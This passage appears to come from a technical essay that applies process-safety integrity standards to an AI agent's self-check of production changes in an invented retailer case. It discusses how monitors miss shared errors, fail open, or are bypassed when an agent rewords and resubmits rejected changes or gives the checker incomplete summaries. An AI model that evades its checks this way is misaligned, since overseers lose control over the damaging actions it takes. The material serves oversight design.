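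Most of this evidence comes from models that answer the same question separately. Goel and colleagues note that checking a solution is easier than producing one for some tasks, which would make a checker more useful than these figures imply. But a plausible wrong answer might persuade a checker that would have answered correctly on its own. To settle this for a particular agent, testers would have to give another developer's model a set of the agent's real dangerous failures and count how many it misses.

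#### A fixed rule outside any model

Suppose ordinary code blocks the deletion of any file that someone has opened in the past 90 days. The rule uses dates and not folder names, so a misreading of "old" can't change its result, and neither can the agent's explanation of its plan.

The rule's drawback is that it can catch only failures involving recently opened files. If those make up 40% of the agent's dangerous failures, the rule's coverage is at most 40%. It would let the agent delete the only copy of a contract that nobody had opened for a year.

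None of the studies of shared errors compares a fixed rule with a second model on the same dangerous actions. The closest comparison is Cao and colleagues' Seaquest experiment, where a one-line rule missed far fewer failures than the checks Codex wrote. A drop in a game's successes is much easier to define than a wrongly deleted folder, so the rule's advantage may not carry over to dangerous actions.

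A rule can also share the agent's errors through the rule's specification or data. If the company's retention policy gives the wrong period, a rule based on that policy will approve the same wrong deletions as the agent. The 90-day rule would fail if the agent could change the recorded dates. If the agent writes the rule, the agent's misconception may end up in the code.

Rules are most useful against misconceptions that the agent and a model-based checker share. If s is 30% and a rule catches half of the failures these misconceptions cause, the limit on combined coverage rises from 70% to 85%.

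## A worked credit claim for an AI agent's self-check

In this invented case, an online retailer uses an AI agent to maintain its production system, the live computers and databases that customers depend on. The agent makes 1,000 changes a day, such as editing a setting, moving data or giving someone access. One change in 1,000 would cause serious damage. The agent reviews each change before making it and cancels any that it judges dangerous. The retailer wants credit for this self-check.

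### From coverage to a failure rate

Without the self-check, the agent would make one damaging change a day, or about 0.042 an hour. The table shows how coverage reduces that rate, and how many planted faults the self-check would have to catch without a miss to show each level of coverage with 95% confidence:

| Coverage | Damaging changes that get through | Rate per hour | Planted faults needed |
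|---|---|---|---|
| None | One a day | 4.2 × 10⁻² | – |
| 90% | One every 10 days | 4.2 × 10⁻³ | 29 |
| 99% | One every 100 days | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 299 |
| 99.976% | One every 11 years | 10⁻⁵ | about 12,500 |

The last row is the upper limit for SIL 1. Over those 11 years the agent would plan about 4,200 damaging changes, and the self-check could miss only one.

This self-check faces a damaging change every day, so the hourly measure applies. If the agent and its self-check count as one control system, 99% coverage leaves 42 times as many damaging changes per hour as SIL 1 allows. A supplier might instead describe 99% coverage as a failure probability of one in 100, which looks like SIL 1 in the low-demand column. IEC (2003), in its guidance on IEC 61511, the standard for process plants, warns that converting the hourly target into a probability can lead engineers to specify too low a SIL.

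Now suppose that 10% of the damaging changes come from misconceptions that the self-check shares. Its coverage then can't exceed 90%, so at best one damaging change gets through every ten days, a rate more than 400 times the SIL 1 limit. The self-check could still catch all 12,500 planted faults if outsiders wrote them, because none may depend on the agent's own misconceptions. If the faults represented the agent's real mistakes, just 29 would have a 95% chance of exposing the problem.

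SIL 1 may not be the right target, since the right target depends on how much damage the retailer can tolerate. If one damaging change every three months were acceptable, 99% coverage would be enough, and the retailer could claim that figure without mentioning a SIL.

### The assessor's checklist

An assessor would make eight demands of the claim:

| Demand | Evidence that would satisfy an assessor | Sign of a weak claim |
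|---|---|---|
| Defined failures | A list of damaging changes, and how often the agent plans each kind | The claim mentions "unsafe actions" without defining them |
| Measured coverage | Results for each kind of failure, on faults that resemble the agent's own | One overall percentage, or a score on a public benchmark |
| Reaction in time | Logs showing that no change starts before its check has finished | An average checking time without the longest one |
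| Safe state | Tests that stop the agent partway through each kind of change | "The agent stops", with nothing about what it leaves behind |
| Monitored check | Regular test changes, and an alarm if the self-check misses one | A self-check that has stopped nothing for weeks |
| Separation | A list of what the agent and its check share, and a measured rate of shared errors | A new prompt for the same model, presented as independence |
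| Independent assessment | Faults and scoring from people outside the development team | One team built the check, wrote the test and marked the results |
| Renewed validation | New results for the exact model, prompt and tools in use | A test older than the latest update |

#### Failures and coverage

The first edition of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003) requires a specification that covers the safe state, response time, expected demand rate and highest acceptable rate of needless trips, among other things. The retailer could write one for its agent. A change might count as damaging if it deletes the last copy of customer data, exposes that data to outsiders or takes the shop offline for more than ten minutes. The limit on needless stops would have to be low, since stopping even 2% of sound changes would mean about 20 needless stops for every damaging change.

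"The agent carries out requests correctly" would not be an adequate definition. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) distinguishes a system requirement, which describes what the system is for, from a safety requirement, which limits the harm it may do even when it works as intended. For a self-driving car, getting into the right lane for a turn is a system requirement, and not forcing other drivers to brake sharply is a safety requirement. If an employee asks the retailer's agent to delete all inactive accounts, and some of those customers are still owed refunds, the agent can carry out the request correctly and still do serious damage.

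Khlaaf also recommends stating the conditions under which the system should work, which the self-driving industry calls the operational design domain. The retailer would specify which databases and tools the agent may use, who may instruct it, and whether it may work during the busiest sales. Khlaaf argues that without such limits, a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess it.

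The rate of one damaging change in 1,000 also needs evidence. Suppose testers let the agent make 10,000 changes to a copy of the system and find ten that would have caused damage. With 95% confidence, the true rate is between about 0.5 and 1.8 per 1,000. At 1.8 per 1,000, even 99.976% coverage would leave the agent well above the SIL 1 limit.

Testers should also include some unfamiliar situations. Lohn (2020) argues in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* that a neural network won't necessarily work well within its intended limits or badly outside them. So the retailer can't use good results on routine maintenance to infer coverage during, for example, a cyberattack.

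#### Time and the safe state

The agent makes a change every 86 seconds on average. If each check takes two minutes, changes will queue up unless several checks run at once. Developers may then be tempted to let a change start before its check finishes. That would violate the timing condition for a single channel, because a bad deletion could destroy the data before the check detects it.

Cancelling a change before it starts usually leaves the system in a safe state, because the old settings stay in place. But IEC asks designers to look for states that are safe individually but hazardous together, such as several vessels releasing gas into the same flare system. The retailer could have a similar problem with security updates, because cancelling 40 in a week could leave the shop open to attack even though cancelling one may do little harm.

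The system must also stay in the safe state until someone resets it, unless the specification says otherwise. An agent could easily break this rule by rewording a rejected change and trying again. If a damaging change has an independent 10% chance of passing each time, the chance that it passes at least once in three attempts is 27%. A damaging change would then get through about every four days instead of every ten. The software should keep a rejected change blocked until a person releases it.

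#### A check that stops working

Suppose the self-check depends on an outside service, and the software treats a missing answer as approval. The service fails twice a year, and each time nobody notices for 30 days. The agent makes 60 damaging changes during those periods. With 90% coverage for the rest of the year, about 91 damaging changes get through over the year, compared with 37 if the self-check had worked all year.

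The retailer could submit an obviously dangerous dummy change every day and raise an alarm if the self-check approves it. This would limit each outage to a day and bring the total down to about 38. The dummy change has to be obvious because its purpose is to show that the self-check is running. A subtle one might get past a working self-check and cause a false alarm. The software should also treat a missing answer as a refusal.

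#### Separation and independent assessment

Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, describe two problems to look for when a monitor supervises a learned component, which are a cause that can disable both and a failure that spreads from one to the other. The retailer's agent could have the second problem if it writes a summary of each change for the self-check to read. If the summary omits that a table holds live orders, the self-check cannot detect this. An assessor would want the self-check to read the actual commands and look up the table for itself.

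To measure the first problem, testers could collect damaging changes that the agent planned on the copy of the system and count how many the self-check approves. Showing that the self-check shares fewer than 1% of the agent's errors would take 299 such changes with no approvals. If one in 1,000 planned changes is damaging, the agent would have to plan about 300,000 changes to produce that many.

For SIL 1, the assessor only has to be someone with no responsibility for the work. The assessor could ask an outsider who hasn't seen the self-check's instructions to write half of the planted faults. If the self-check catches far more of the developers' faults than the outsider's, the developers' faults are probably too easy. Cao and colleagues found this kind of gap in their Seaquest experiment.

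#### After an update

Morikawa and Matsubara conclude that developers must revalidate the whole system after any retraining, because they can't trace the effects of retraining in enough detail to test only the affected parts. The same reasoning applies to a new prompt.

The amount of work depends heavily on the claim. If a person needs five minutes to write and score each planted fault, a new set of 299 takes about 25 hours. A set of 12,500 takes more than 1,000 hours, or over half a working year. A retailer that updates its agent every month could maintain a claim of 99% but would struggle to maintain a SIL 1 claim.

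### The tenfold limit for ordinary controls

Process plants rely on many controls that nobody designed to a safety standard, and IEC 61511 limits how much credit engineers can claim for them. Under clause 9.3.2 of the 2016 edition, an engineer may claim a risk reduction factor of at most 10 for a protection layer in the ordinary control system. Clause 9.4.2 of the 2003 edition set nearly the same limit, requiring a factor "below 10". SIL 1 starts just above a factor of 10, so anyone who claims more has to design the control to the standard.

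Even for a factor of 10, the IEC guidance calls for a reliability analysis or performance data, control over who can access and change the system, and independence from whatever caused the hazard. Ed Marszal, who heads the consultancy Kenexis and sits on one of the standards committees, adds that the plant must document and regularly test the function.

Marszal's main example is a furnace that heats a liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow drops, the tubes can overheat and burst. The ordinary control system can respond by turning the flame down to a minimum. This response can earn credit for a factor of 10 if a failed pump caused the low flow, but it probably earns nothing if the flow controller caused it, because the response relies on the same flow sensor as the controller.

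In any one accident sequence, the 2016 edition allows the ordinary control system to serve as at most the cause and one protection layer, or as two protection layers. The two roles must also be separate enough to support the claim. According to Marszal, layers that share only the central processor can reach a combined factor of 100, but not 1,000.

The retailer's agent causes the hazard, so by analogy it could provide at most one layer, with a factor of up to 10. Its self-check is probably not separate enough for that. Two control functions can share a processor because, as in the pressure trip, the processor is seldom what fails. An agent that checks itself uses the same model for the work and the check, and the model is the source of the mistakes. IEC 61511 doesn't count a standby controller as independent of the main one if they share things like firmware. Using a second copy of the same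 model as the checker raises a similar problem.

If an assessor did accept the self-check as a layer, the retailer could claim only 90% coverage, even after measuring 99%. At the claimed 90%, a damaging change would get through every ten days. The 10% of shared errors gave the same result, but that is a coincidence of the chosen numbers. The 90% limit applies here only by analogy, since IEC 61511 covers process plants and not online shops.

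IEC 61511 also contains the 10⁻⁵ per hour rule for ordinary control systems. In another Kenexis episode, Marszal calls that figure pessimistic, because at that rate a small plant with 100 control loops would have about ten failures a year. Without its self-check, the retailer's agent fails at about 4,000 times the 10⁻⁵ per hour rate.

### A limit outside the agent

*The Loss of Control Playbook*, a 2025 proposal for policymakers, recommends restricting where an AI system operates, what it can do and which permissions it has. The playbook favours these restrictions because they largely avoid uncertainty about the system's capabilities and inclinations. The retailer could apply this approach in two ways.

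One is a permission rule. Suppose the retailer's records show that 90% of damaging changes involve one of five operations, such as deleting a table or changing access rights. The retailer blocks the agent's account from performing these operations and has people carry them out. A damaging change then gets through every ten days, the same as with 90% coverage, but this result doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. The rule creates extra work for people, who have to make 20 changes a day if 2% of all changes use those operations.

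The other is a delay that allows reversal. The system keeps the old version of everything for 24 hours, so staff can restore it if they notice a problem by then. If staff discover 90% of the damage within a day through sales monitoring and customer complaints, lasting damage occurs once every ten days, though the shop may be offline for hours before they restore it. Process engineers would call this mitigation, because it reduces the consequences instead of preventing the event. It also doesn't help if the agent has exposed customer data.

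Keeping old versions for a week can make slow detection useful, but only if something outside the agent looks for damage during that week.

If all these protections are independent, their effects multiply:

| Protection | Lasting damage | Rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Self-check with 90% coverage | Every 10 days | 4.2 × 10⁻³ |
| Permission rule | Every 10 days | 4.2 × 10⁻³ |
| Permission rule and delay | Every 100 days | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
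| Permission rule, delay and self-check | Every 1,000 days | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ |

Even all three together leave the rate about four times as high as the SIL 1 limit.

#### When the layers are not independent

Process engineers multiply factors this way in a layer of protection analysis. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) explains that the method requires the layers to be independent of each other and of the initiating event. Otherwise, engineers need a fault tree, a diagram that traces how combinations of failures lead to the hazard. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026), a framework for calculating the risk an AI agent still poses after safeguards, treats its main risk terms as independent and leaves the correlations between them to future work.

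Multiplying the risk reductions of two systems can greatly overstate their combined effect. IEC gives the example of a shutdown system that reduces risk about 3,300-fold. Multiplying would give a ten-million-fold reduction for two such systems, but IEC calls this incorrect because both may share a specification, a technology or a maintenance mistake. It suggests making the second system simpler and building it from components as different as possible from those in the first.

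The retailer's permission rule and self-check could have a similar problem. The rule stops obviously dangerous changes, so the damaging changes it lets through are probably unusual ones, which the agent may also find hard to judge. If the self-check misses half of those instead of a tenth, a damaging change gets through every 20 days instead of every 100.

#### Less evidence for the self-check

An external limit also reduces how much the retailer has to prove about the agent. If the permission rule removed 99% of the damaging changes, the self-check would need only 97.6% coverage to reach the SIL 1 limit. The retailer could show that coverage with 124 planted faults instead of about 12,500.

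Those faults would have to come from the 1% of damaging changes that the rule lets through. To show that the rule removes the other 99%, the retailer would also need records of 299 damaging changes, all of which used a forbidden operation. At one damaging change a day, collecting them would take about ten months. If the self-check shared 10% of the remaining errors, the rate could not fall below 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

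The tenfold limit would also apply to the rule if the retailer built it as ordinary software. But a short program that compares each command with a list is much easier to develop to a safety standard than an AI model is. Even a well-built program would miss damaging changes that use none of the listed operations.

### How much credit should a self-check get?

#### No credit

Khlaaf argues that engineers can't measure the safety of software by treating its failures as random, and that hardware methods suit AI even less. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) similarly argues that the usual approach, in which a safety integrity level (SIL) determines the required safety measures, can hardly work for machine learning. It proposes assurance cases instead. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system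 is safe enough for a particular use. Both works object to how credit is given, so neither rules out all reliance on a self-check.

*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, argues that the 80–99% accuracy AI models typically aim for falls far short of the failure rates that SILs require, and gives this as a reason why railways do not currently use AI in SIL-rated functions. The conclusion may be right, but an accuracy figure means little unless we know how often the system acts. A component that makes one decision a year with 99% accuracy would fail about once a century, while the retailer's agent is already 99.9% accurate and would cause damage every day.

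In one of Morikawa and Matsubara's designs, an external monitor takes on the full integrity level and the learned component counts as having no safety role. An engineer interviewed by Heyn and colleagues objected that safety should come from the model and the monitor together. The engineer has a point, because a more careful agent would send fewer damaging changes to the permission rule. But counting that benefit in the safety claim would again require evidence about the agent.

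#### Limited credit as one layer

The tenfold limit for ordinary controls is the clearest numerical precedent for this position, though Marszal does not discuss AI. It suits a self-check that clearly helps but can't meet a safety standard. The main objection is that IEC 61511 requires the layer to be separate from the cause of the hazard, and a self-check by the same model may not meet that requirement.

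In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn proposes applying safety integrity levels to AI and notes that a system can be more reliable than its parts. The paper's example is the car safety standard, which lets designers meet its highest level, ASIL D, with two properly independent ASIL B components. Designers can also limit where the system operates, for example by keeping self-driving cars to sunny, dry areas. Both ideas support combining a self-check with an external limit, but not adding a second check that makes the same mistakes.

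*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which covers safety cases for the most advanced AI models, also allows for integrity levels. It describes how safety engineers assess the risk, set a target SIL and then work out how to achieve the necessary reduction, and it argues that safety assurance techniques can transfer to these models. Following this order, the retailer would first decide how many damaging changes it can tolerate, then give the self-check a share of the reduction.

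#### Credit earned by statistical evidence

In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Braband, of the train maker Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the certification company TÜV Rheinland, make the case for a statistical claim. They regard many AI models as statistical models whose error rate can be predicted, even if individual errors can't. A designer can therefore set aside part of the SIL's allowance for random dangerous failures to cover the AI's errors. If the retailer's hardware used a fifth of the SIL 1 allowance, the self-check would need 99.981% coverage, and demonstrating that would take about 15,600 planted faults.

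Experience in use could replace planted faults as evidence. Braband and Schäbe give a minimum of 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1, but that corresponds to a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. Showing the SIL 1 limit of 10⁻⁵ with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 failure-free hours, or 34 years for the retailer's agent. In that time the agent would plan about 12,500 damaging changes, and the self-check would have to catch them all. Relying on experience therefore requires as many successful detections as testing with planted faults. The faults would be real, but any that the self-check missed would cause actual damage.

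Braband and Schäbe acknowledge that failure-free hours are hard to accumulate, so they make analysis of the model a main part of the assessment. Their worked example sorts objects into "left" and "right" from a single measurement that follows a normal distribution, which lets them calculate the error rate. They call the example academic because engineers can't assume such a distribution in practice. An agent that reads commands, databases and written requests is much harder to analyse, so the retailer would have to rely almost entirely on tests.

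Khlaaf's objection is strongest against adding up failure rates for parts of an AI system. Testing the whole agent avoids that problem, and Khlaaf's operational design domain would define the conditions for the test. The remaining difficulty is the amount of evidence, because the retailer could realistically plant 299 faults after every update but probably not 12,500. With 299 faults, statistical evidence could support at most a hundredfold reduction, or a tenfold one if the self-check shares 10% of the agent's errors.
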